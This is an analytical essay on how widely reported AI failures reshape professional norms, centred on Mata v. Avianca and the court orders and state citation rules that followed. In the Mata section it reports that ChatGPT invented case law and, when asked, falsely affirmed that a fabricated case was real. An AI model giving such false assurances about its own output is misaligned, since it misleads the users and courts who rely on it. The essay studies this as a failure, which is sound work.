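# How single well-known AI failures change professional norms, and how fast

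## What makes one AI failure change a profession?

Lawyers, doctors, police officers and many other professionals now use AI at work, and the systems make mistakes. Most of these mistakes are known only within one office or hospital. A few become known across a whole profession, and some of those lead to new guidance, training or law. Political scientists have studied the same process after oil spills, nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, and organisational researchers have asked how much people can learn from a single event. Research on AI failures is newer and relies mostly on collections of news reports.

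Detroit police made three false arrests with the help of facial recognition software, and one lawsuit against the department succeeded. The department then changed how officers use the software. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how people respond to AI failures, Richards, Benn and Zilka report that the department publicly promised more safeguards while continuing to defend the technology.

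A *salient failure* is a single AI failure that most members of a profession have heard of because the press reported it widely. A *professional norm* is a shared expectation about how members of a profession should work. It may be an informal habit, written guidance, something schools teach, or a rule with penalties. An order from one police department binds only its own officers, so Detroit's change would become a norm of policing only if other departments came to expect the same.

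A *failure mode* is one way in which a system or its use goes wrong; in Detroit it was a mistaken face match that ended in an arrest. A *patch*, such as a ban on arrests that rest on a face match alone, stops only one known failure mode. A *general fix* reduces a whole class of failure modes, including some that nobody has seen yet. In Chicago, prosecutors relied on audio from ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings, in a murder case against an innocent man. He spent nearly a year in custody before they dropped the case for lack of evidence. A rule about face matches would not have helped him, but a rule that police must find independent evidence before they act on any automated lead might have. The difference between a patch and a general fix is one of degree, because whoever writes the rule can define the same failure narrowly, as a wrong face match, or broadly,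 as a wrong lead from a machine.

### What a response can consist of

After an AI failure, a company can withdraw or change the product. Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its release, and Tesla recalled about 50,000 vehicles and dropped an "Assertive" driving mode after regulators raised safety concerns. Employers or regulators can also punish the people or firms involved. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) mentions the German magazine *Die Aktuelle*, which dismissed its editor-in-chief over a fake interview written by AI, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which the US Federal Trade Commission barred from using facial recognition for five years. Both responses deal with the case at hand. Other editors may draw a lesson from the dismissal, but they have to work out for themselves what it is.

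Professional bodies publish guidance, which is advice that usually carries no penalty. Training puts that advice into courses. Binding rules do carry penalties. Taiwan's legislature, for example, made it a crime to create or distribute deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. Insurance and contract terms are private agreements. An insurer can refuse to cover mistakes made with AI, or a client can require a supplier to disclose its use of AI. These terms bind only the parties who sign, but a practitioner who cannot work without insurance may find them as hard to avoid as a law.

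Xiao and colleagues counted how often different responses followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI controversies maintained by volunteers. They developed their categories by hand from 200 cases, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to classify the whole set. On a sample that people had also coded, the model identified actions with 87% accuracy. One incident can appear in several rows.

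| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Penalty or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
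| Permanent end of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

Half of the incidents drew a statement, and 7% drew a change in law or policy. The 7% figure both overcounts and undercounts changes in professional norms. It includes company policies, such as TikTok's decision to add a Dutch version of its privacy policy, as well as statutes. But the classification scheme has no separate category for professional guidance, training or insurance, where much of a profession's response would appear.

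Estimates also depend on which incidents are counted. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of 480 incidents, several times the share in the table. They excluded scams, impersonation and misinformation, where there is often no product to recall, and searched the reports for words such as "recall" and "shutdown", which probably produced some false positives. Most of the withdrawals came after the harm and under outside pressure. Legal proceedings or outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators brought 456 of the 480 incidents to light, and the organisations' own monitoring caught the other 24. The true share caught internally must be higher, because failures that a company finds and repairs quietly rarely enter such a database, but the rest of the profession doesn't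 hear about those repairs either.

### Why most failures change little

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how a problem reaches a government's agenda in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (summarised in *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Kingdon described policy-making as three streams. The problem stream holds the troubles that compete for officials' attention, the policy stream holds proposals already worked out, and the politics stream holds the party balance, the wishes of interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood. When the streams join, a *policy window* opens, a short period in which advocates can get their proposal onto a crowded agenda. Statistics and programme reviews can point to a problem, but Kingdon thought that problems often also need "a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or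 an official's own experience.

A case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, shows the streams joining. In October 2023 the school learned that AI-made fake nude images of female students had circulated among their classmates that summer. The police struggled to investigate because they could not recover any of the images. Parents organised meetings and asked for training on the misuse of AI. A 14-year-old student who said she was one of more than 30 victims started a charity and met lawmakers in Washington. New Jersey committed to drafting a law, and the event gave two members of Congress, one from each party, an occasion to reintroduce an existing bill, the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act.

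Similarly, public anger after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on oil spill clean-ups, according to *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997). The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. For a profession, the closest equivalent to a pending bill is probably an existing duty that someone can enforce. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge could use existing rules to punish lawyers for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

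Birkland also turned Kingdon's loose idea of a crisis into a definition that researchers could apply. A potential *focusing event* is sudden and relatively rare. It harms, or reveals possible harm to, a definable area or "community of interest". Policy makers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

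A profession is a community of interest in this sense, and the 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco fits the definition of a focusing event well. Many other serious AI harms do not. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many of the children ended up in foster care. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) found it unclear when the faulty algorithm entered the process or when the harm stopped. Slow harms can still have large effects once the evidence accumulates, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over this one in January 2021. DeLeo and colleagues accept this, and see no clear line between a focusing event and quickly worsening statistics.

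They also cite research in which one-off events tended not to open windows for policy change. Those windows opened after a jurisdiction or its neighbours had built up experience of the same problem. If the same is true of professions, a famous failure will often get the credit for a change that earlier, less dramatic failures had made more likely.

Even when a window for change opens, useful change may not follow. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, distinguish several outcomes. Attention means that the press and officials talk about the problem, and agenda change means that government starts to explore what it might do. Policy change is a new law or rule. Learning means that policy makers apply new information, either about whether their tools work or about what the problem is and what causes it. One outcome does not guarantee the next. School shootings in the United States get enormous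 attention but seldom change policy. Nor does a new law prove that policy makers have learned anything, since many laws just send more money to existing programmes without any check on whether they work.

*Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (Birkland, 2009) describes the clearest case of a government changing policy without learning the right lesson. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon performed reasonably well on September 11, 2001. The more plausible failures were elsewhere, such as in intelligence gathering. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states and towns deal with disasters, into a new Department of Homeland Security. Money and attention went to terrorism, and preparation for natural hazards suffered. Birkland concedes that FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks and that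 Hurricane Katrina, which struck in 2005, might have overwhelmed any agency. Katrina therefore does not prove the argument, but the reorganisation still addressed a weakness that the attacks had not revealed.

### How one event becomes a lesson

Policy theory explains when officials act, but it is less useful for explaining why thousands of people settle on the same view of an event, which a professional norm requires. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In the informational part of the process, someone voices a fear, and people who know little about the matter take it as evidence and repeat it. In the reputational part, people who have doubts go along to win approval or avoid censure. As more people talk, examples come to mind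 more easily and the danger seems more likely. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an *availability cascade*, and those who try to start one, for selfish or generous reasons, availability entrepreneurs. The Westfield student with her charity would count as one.

Their main example is Love Canal, a disused waterway near Niagara Falls where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste before the area became a neighbourhood. In 1978 alarming newspaper stories prompted a resident, Lois Gibbs, to organise petitions and protests. Officials who questioned the danger risked fierce criticism. Governments paid to move hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting such a law before the story broke, so this is another example of Kingdon's waiting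 solution. Kuran and Sunstein report that later studies found no abnormal health trends among residents, and they consider it unproven that the site ever posed a significant risk. They made that judgement in 1999, while arguing that regulators should be more insulated from public pressure. They grant that such campaigns can also do good by forcing debate on long-ignored problems. Their account of the mechanism does not depend on whether Love Canal was dangerous.

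Both pressures ought to be strong inside a profession, where members watch one another and depend on their reputations. A hospital director who knows little about chatbots may sensibly treat a neighbouring hospital's ban as evidence about their risks. Another director may think the ban pointless and copy it anyway, because doing nothing after a famous failure looks negligent. An outsider sees the same ban in both cases, so the rapid spread of a norm is weak evidence that it addresses the largest risk or that the people who adopted it believe in it.

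*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations draw conclusions from events that happen once or hardly ever, as they often have to. An organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant and to be right about it, and these aims can conflict. The Detroit arrests support at least two lessons, and a department could agree on either: that the software is unreliable, or that officers need more evidence before an arrest whatever tool they use.

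March and colleagues argue that an event is critical because of its place in the course of history, its place in the development of belief, and its power as a metaphor. These criteria help explain why the fame of an AI failure matches its harm so poorly. Anyone can picture a lawyer citing a court case that never happened. Hospital researchers found that a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors than its developer had advertised. That program could affect many seriously ill patients, but there is no single scene to remember.

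Organisations can learn more from a rare event by studying it in greater detail. They can also study a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Richards and colleagues cite an analysis by Carl Macrae, who identified twenty-four sources of risk, from technical to cultural, in the first crash in which an automated vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae could do this because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. No such reports exist for most AI failures. March and colleagues also do not claim that richer study necessarily produces valid knowledge or better performance.

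### AI incidents as a test

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harms and near harms involving AI. Its founders modelled it on aviation's accident databases. In 2023 its editors began tagging reports that contained a response, meaning an official public statement from the system's developer or deployer (the organisation that put it to use). Under the database's guidance, a good response covers what happened, why, and what the organisation will do to repair the harm and prevent a repeat.

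Richards and colleagues downloaded the database on March 10, 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted every incident by developer, deployer and type of victim. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one tagged response. Of those reports, 163 had the tag. Finally, they grouped similar incidents and compared those that had drawn a response with those that had not.

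Only five of the 163 tagged reports met the editors' definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, and another was a report from the maker of a security robot that had run into a toddler in a shopping centre. Even in these, the organisations said they intended to learn but not what they had learned. In other reports, a company answered a journalist's question, often by blaming someone else. *Sports Illustrated*'s publisher, for example, blamed an outside supplier when reporters asked about articles by apparently fake authors. The rest recorded what victims, parents and legislators did.

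Incidents with an obvious culprit did not seem more likely to draw a response. Those in which one organisation had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Richards and colleagues suggest that people with nobody to hold to account turn to lawmakers instead. This is plausible and fits the Westfield case, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. An unknown company cannot issue a statement, so the responses tagged in that group are all public reactions, while those in the other groups also include company statements. The group is also small, at about 14 of the 48 incidents with responses.

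Existing authority looks like a better predictor. The researchers found responses to seven incidents in which a company had harmed users of a system it both built and ran. In three of these, officials held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. In the other four, the company mostly acknowledged the problem or temporarily switched off a feature. Among incidents in which a government body had harmed the public, the researchers found only one response, from Detroit, which had lost a lawsuit. The seven ShotSpotter incidents drew none. The study's appendix also lists a case in which a lawyer presented false case law from ChatGPT and the court discovered the problem.

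Whether a failure is repeated and whom it harms also seem to matter. The database held 41 Tesla crashes among the incidents that harmed users. Reporters on automated driving have tended to blame the human driver, but when Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles, some began to blame the company. One article on a collision with a police car counted it as the third of its kind. This agrees with the finding that windows open after experience accumulates. The victim's identity may have affected Microsoft's responses. It wrote a blog post after Tay offended users, but when an organisation was harmed, it opened an official investigation within a month. These are only two cases, too few to support a general conclusion.

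All of this evidence comes from news reports, and adding more incidents would not remove the limits this creates. Every incident in the database had already attracted some coverage, so the data cannot be used to test whether coverage causes change. The number of reports per incident is also a poor measure of attention, because a few prolific volunteers submit many of them and stop when they run out of time or interest. The reports are almost all in English and seldom contain enough technical detail to establish a cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as a still "nascent" discipline in AI safety. Changes such as a hospital rewriting its training course or an insurer adding an exclusion rarely make the news, so a profession could change its habits thoroughly without the change appearing in the 163 reports.

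The database also cannot show whether a kind of failure has become rarer. Paeth and colleagues, who help run it, point out that a popular language model with even a small error rate can mislead thousands of people in similar ways. Editors may record that as one incident or a few. The count may also rise after a famous failure only because journalists know what to look for.

### Changed norms and fewer failures

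Changes in norms appear in documents and habits. Court orders, guidelines, course outlines and insurance policies are dated, so we can calculate the *response time*, which is the time from a failure, or from the day it became public, to a given change in norms. Habits are harder to date, but surveys can detect some of them.

Determining whether the failure rate fell requires different evidence: a count of failures, an estimate of how much professionals used AI, and some idea of how closely anyone was checking. Suppose courts find twice as many *fabricated citations*, references to nonexistent sources that a language model produces and someone passes off as real, in the year after a new rule. If lawyers used AI four times as often that year, the rate per use has halved. If judges also began to check every reference, the count could have doubled with no change in how lawyers behave. Even a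 real fall in fabricated citations would not show whether lawyers had become better at catching actual cases that the model had misdescribed.

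## How did courts and bar associations respond to the first famous fake citations?

*Mata v. Avianca* began in February 2022 as an ordinary injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes, with dates, what Mata's lawyers did next.

### From the filing to the penalty

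Avianca moved the case to federal court and in January 2023 asked Castel to dismiss it because it was filed too late. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability, injured passengers have two years to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he had heard about from press reports and family and thought was a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue his point, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, "specific holdings" and more cases, ChatGPT made them up.

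Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cited cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Schwartz's points. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Castel also searched for the cases and could not find them, and on April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to produce nine of them.

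LoDuca asked for more time and falsely claimed to be on vacation (Schwartz was the one going away). On April 25 he submitted what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight decisions, but six were fakes generated by ChatGPT. One of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and changes, without explanation, into a different man's complaint that the airline kept him off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but he did not tell the court. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and the reply was that it was real and available in the main legal databases.

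On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT, and *The New York Times* reported the story on May 27, on its front page according to the legal news site Above the Law. After a hearing on June 8, Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm on June 22. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. He did not refer them for professional discipline, and he dismissed Mata's claim. He took the publicity into account when deciding how much more deterrence the lawyers needed, and he thought they were unlikely to do it again.

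### The duties that already applied

Existing rules already covered fake citations, so Castel did not need one about AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a paper filed in a federal civil case certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. A lawyer who keeps defending an argument after learning that it is baseless also breaks the rule. New York's Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or to leave one uncorrected. Castel saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool for help.

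Rule 11 punishes only some mistakes, however. When a judge starts the proceedings, as Castel did, the appeals court above him requires proof of bad faith. When the opposing side starts them, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that the court can punish a filing that was merely unreasonable. Castel found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing a document without reading any of the cases in it, and that Schwartz did so by staying silent about *Varghese*. He wrote that sloppy research would only have been unreasonable, and that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April. A lawyer who mistakenly relied on a chatbot's fake citations but admitted it at once might therefore have escaped a penalty.

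### Standing orders

On May 30, three days after the *Times* story, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court for northern Texas issued a *standing order*, a rule that one judge sets for every case in that judge's courtroom. A day later the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson sent other lawyers an alert, *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023). Three more federal judges had issued orders by June 8, two weeks before Castel decided whether to punish anyone, so they were responding to news of the failure rather than to a ruling.

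Two law professors and a computer scientist, Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), collected these early orders and two from Canada in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, which argues against such orders. The last row of the table is a later order, the *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio.

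| Judge or court | Date | Tools covered | What people filing papers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr, northern Texas | May 30, 2023 | Generative AI | Certify at the start of a case that they will not use it for drafting, or that a person will check the text |
| Baylson, eastern Pennsylvania | June 6, 2023 | Any AI | Disclose any use and certify that they have verified every citation |
| Fuentes, northern Illinois | June 8, 2023 | Generative AI | Name the tool and explain how they used it |
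| Vaden, Court of International Trade | June 8, 2023 | Generative AI | Identify the program and the passages, and certify that no confidential business information leaked |
| Court of King's Bench, Manitoba | June 23, 2023 | Any AI | Explain how they used it |
| Supreme Court of Yukon | June 26, 2023 | Any AI | Name the tool and its purpose |
| Boyko, northern Ohio | Later | Any AI except search engines | Not use it |

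The judges agreed that they should act but chose different remedies. Starr's certificate was a promise about future filings, and he would strike the papers of anyone who had not made it. Under his rule, people could check AI-drafted text only against printed law reports or traditional databases. Baylson's order covered all AI, though he later told a reporter that he was "not banning AI", according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Vaden was concerned that a lawyer might paste a company's secrets into a chatbot. *Mata* seems to have given him an occasion to address this risk, although it was unrelated to what went wrong in that case.

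The Canadian courts acted within about a month of the *Times* story, although the failure had happened in another country. Each direction applied to a whole court, so the rules didn't vary between courtrooms. But the directions mainly required lawyers to disclose their use of AI. A lawyer could comply by reporting the use of ChatGPT for research and still submit an invented case, though the judge would at least know which filings to check first.

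Courts kept issuing orders on AI, and their requirements still varied. The federal judges of western North Carolina required every brief to come with a certificate that AI had not been used to prepare it. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that in May 2025 José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, began requiring lawyers to mark which portions AI had generated, name the tools and certify the citations. *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) announced a disclosure form that the federal bankruptcy court for southern California introduced in January 2026.

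By November 2025 "hundreds of state and federal judges" had issued or amended orders, rules or guidance on AI, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). That figure is better evidence of how widely the concern had spread than of how strict the courts had become, because some orders ban AI while others only remind people of duties they already have, as Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* points out.

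### The case against special orders

Grossman and colleagues, including Grimm, a retired federal judge, accepted that judges had the power to issue such orders but thought the orders redundant. Rule 11 already covers briefs, and Rule 26(g) requires a similar signature on documents the two sides exchange before trial. Professional conduct rules require competence, honesty towards the court and care with clients' secrets, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose the right to practise. Grossman and colleagues found it hard to see what one judge's order would add if all these rules did not deter lawyers.

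They also thought the orders were unclear. Lawyers might not know whether to disclose using Grammarly, which corrects and revises prose. Legal databases already used AI to interpret searches typed in ordinary language. Baylson's order covered AI used "in any way", so lawyers arguably had to disclose such a search even if it could only return real cases. Word processors were about to include language models as well. A lawyer with cases before several judges would have to learn each one's definition and risk a penalty for getting it wrong. Disclosure might also reveal part of a lawyer's strategy, which courts normally let lawyers keep private.

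Their last objection was that the orders would discourage legitimate use, especially by people who cannot afford a lawyer and might get real help from a chatbot. They gave no measurements of this effect, and in the summer of 2023 there had hardly been time to make any. They also did not object to requiring unrepresented people to disclose their use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with this concern. They wanted public warnings, or court-wide rules written after public comment, instead of individual orders.

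The argument about deterrence is weaker than the argument about confusion. Deterrence works on people who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could invent a case. Castel rejected his claim that he kept believing this until May, but did not find that he knew otherwise when he first used the tool. A lawyer in that position needs a warning more than a threat, and a required certificate that mentions invented citations warns everyone who files. The *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the federal court for central Florida, gives this kind of reason when it says it is "imperative" that everyone who files papers understand the risks. But a notice on a court's website, which Grossman and colleagues favoured, would give the same information, and any warning becomes less useful as more people learn of the risk.

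Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes seems to have reached a similar view of his own order. He told a panel at the American Bar Association's annual meeting that he withdrew it after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome (Law360, *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*). Little changed for careful lawyers in his court. They no longer had to name the AI tool they used, but Rule 11, which the order had relied on for the checking of citations, still applied.

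The same dispute decided the outcome of the first attempt at an AI rule for a federal appeals court. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed adding a line to a certificate that lawyers already sign about things like typeface and page limits. Lawyers would certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting, or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis", for accuracy. The public could comment until January 4, 2024 (King & Spalding, *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use*, 2024). The comments were largely negative, according to eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Certification Rule* (2024), which cites Reuters. Many lawyers argued that existing rules were enough, though a few thought the proposal didn't go far enough.

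The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule in June 2024. In its one-paragraph *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminds lawyers to check their filings "as the rules already require" and warns that "I used AI" will not be an excuse. Grimm called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, and he and Grossman hoped that other courts would follow.

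### Professional guidance and training

Bar associations mostly held that the existing duties were sufficient and that lawyers needed help applying them. The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary national body. Its model conduct rules guide almost every state, but its opinions on them are only advisory. The ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024, fourteen months after the *Times* story. *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice*, a legal ethics newsletter, describes the opinion as an analysis of existing duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision that also covers fees and communication with clients. The New York City Bar reached much the same conclusions shortly afterwards in Formal Opinion 2024-5.

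The opinion took far longer than Starr's order and covers much more, including fees, which nobody had complained about in *Mata*. A judge reacting to a headline is more likely to start with the problem it reported, while an ethics committee that goes through its rules one duty at a time will also find problems that the famous case did not raise.

Some states added the advice to their rulebooks. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Florida added warnings about generative AI to the official comments on four of its conduct rules, according to an order from Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026). The ABA's model rules already included broader advice before ChatGPT was released, in a comment on the duty of competence that tells lawyers to keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology".

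The firm in *Mata* was among the first to change its training. Before Castel ruled, it had bought wider access to its research database and arranged a compulsory course on technology and AI for its lawyers, so Castel decided that ordering more education would be redundant. In the spring of 2024, the Florida Bar approved a continuing education course whose title began "My AI Did It!" Losey (2024) notes in *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Decides Not To Adopt Its Proposed Rule* that the Fifth Circuit's notice used nearly the same words a month later.

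Courts also began to train their own judges and staff. New York's court system made AI training compulsory for both groups in October 2025 and limited them to approved AI products, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025). The state bar association later offered a lunchtime session, *Part 161, "Use of Artificial Intelligence"*, on the courts' new AI rule and the penalties for invented citations. These individual courses and policies do not show what share of practising lawyers have had any such training, or how many law schools and firms now require it.

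### The state rules of 2026

In 2026 several states amended their general rules for court papers to address fabricated citations. In Florida, differing local orders led to a statewide rule. Over several months, some of the state's judicial circuits had adopted their own requirements for disclosing AI use and certifying accuracy. On May 28, 2026 the Florida Supreme Court replaced them all. Under its decision SC2026-0673, *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a court document, lawyer or not, now also represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

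A second order issued the same day, *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), barred Florida's courts from keeping or creating their own disclosure and certification requirements. The court called the local orders reasonable but "a patchwork". The Eighteenth Circuit cancelled its order four days later. Florida accepted the complaint about conflicting rules but rejected the view that existing rules were sufficient. The court also invited comments only after adopting the change, although Grossman and colleagues had thought asking for comments beforehand was the most useful step.

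New York left individual judges more freedom. Bloomberg Government's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026) reports that an advisory committee of the state's courts argued in January 2026 against both bans and compulsory disclosure, and preferred a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper". The resulting rule, Part 161, took effect on June 1. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) states that courts should not prohibit AI or require lawyers to disclose its use, because lawyers' duties are the same whatever tools they use. Judges may still adopt their own rules, but the order encourages them to use a model text, which requires people who use AI to review their papers and make sure they contain no invented cases, statutes or other material.

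Texas published its proposal on June 26, 2026 and expected it to take effect in October. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would make every signature a statement that the signer has verified the filing, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". Including holdings, which are what courts decided, matters because *Mata* involved more than invented cases. Almost all of the real cases in the March 1 filing also failed to support the points for which Schwartz cited them. The Texas text plainly covers a real case with an invented holding, which Florida's phrase "accurately cited" may or may not cover. The Texas court added that it did not want the rule to settle disputes over how to interpret real decisions.

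The Texas and Florida texts also weaken the claim that such rules merely repeat old duties. Under the old Texas rule, a judge could punish a groundless filing only if the signer had acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. The proposed duty to verify citations has no such condition. In Florida, signers vouch for the grounds of a document "to the best of" their knowledge, but the new line about authorities omits that qualification. Read literally, both rules would cover a lawyer who honestly believed a chatbot's fake citations, even though a federal judge acting on their own initiative under Rule 11 might be unable to punish that lawyer. Judges may apply the rules more gently. The Texas draft requires them to presume good faith, keep penalties proportionate, and, before dismissing a case, either try lesser penalties or explain why those would not work.

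Other courts adopted rules specifically for AI. Connecticut's state judges required people to verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and threatened penalties that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Oklahoma's highest criminal court adopted a rule on generative AI in its *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026). A wider attempt to write AI rules for the federal courts met concerns about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI, and officials were close to shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

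In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, took up the idea that the Fifth Circuit had abandoned. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged to Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court wanted a rule because it kept receiving AI-assisted papers from people who hadn't done so (InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) summarizes the interview in Ukrainian). The court adopted the rule on November 20, almost three and a half years after the *Times* story. It was the first such rule in a federal appeals court. From January 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). If they don't, the court can strike the document,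 treat the affected argument as waived, dismiss the appeal or make them pay part of the other side's legal fees.

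## Did fake citations become rarer after the rules changed?

When the *Mata* story broke in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison expected it to "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that expectation naive. When he wrote, a public database listed 116 court decisions from 12 countries about material that AI had invented, including 20 from that month.

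Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. The total had reached 719 by January 2026, according to *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026). In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reported a total of 2,203, including 1,264 cases from 2026. The newest figure is 2,334, from an interview with Charlotin published on November 23, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

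Fake citation cases did not become rarer in the first two and a half years after *Mata*, but they may have started to decline in 2026. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven and a half weeks of the fourth.

### Is the fall in 2026 real?

The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds many decisions late. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 1,390 decisions are from 2026 and 944 are from earlier years. The whole database held only 719 in January, so he must have added more than 200 of the older decisions after that count. The figures for autumn 2026 will probably grow in the same way.

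The total's growth rate is less affected by this delay, and it has slowed too. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* page listed 1,455 cases on May 17, and the legal data company Vaquill reported that the database held 2,184 on October 10, an increase of about five a day. From then until the interview, it gained about three and a half a day. The rate also depends on how hard Charlotin searches, but I would guess at least part of the slowdown is real.

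Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. The timing fits his explanation better than one based on the new state rules. Courts issue decisions months after the filings in question (almost four months in *Mata*), so their spring 2026 decisions mostly concern papers filed before Florida and New York changed their rules around the start of June. The Tenth Circuit's rule takes effect only in January 2027. Older standing orders and training courses may have helped slowly, but the number of cases kept climbing through 2025 while both were spreading.

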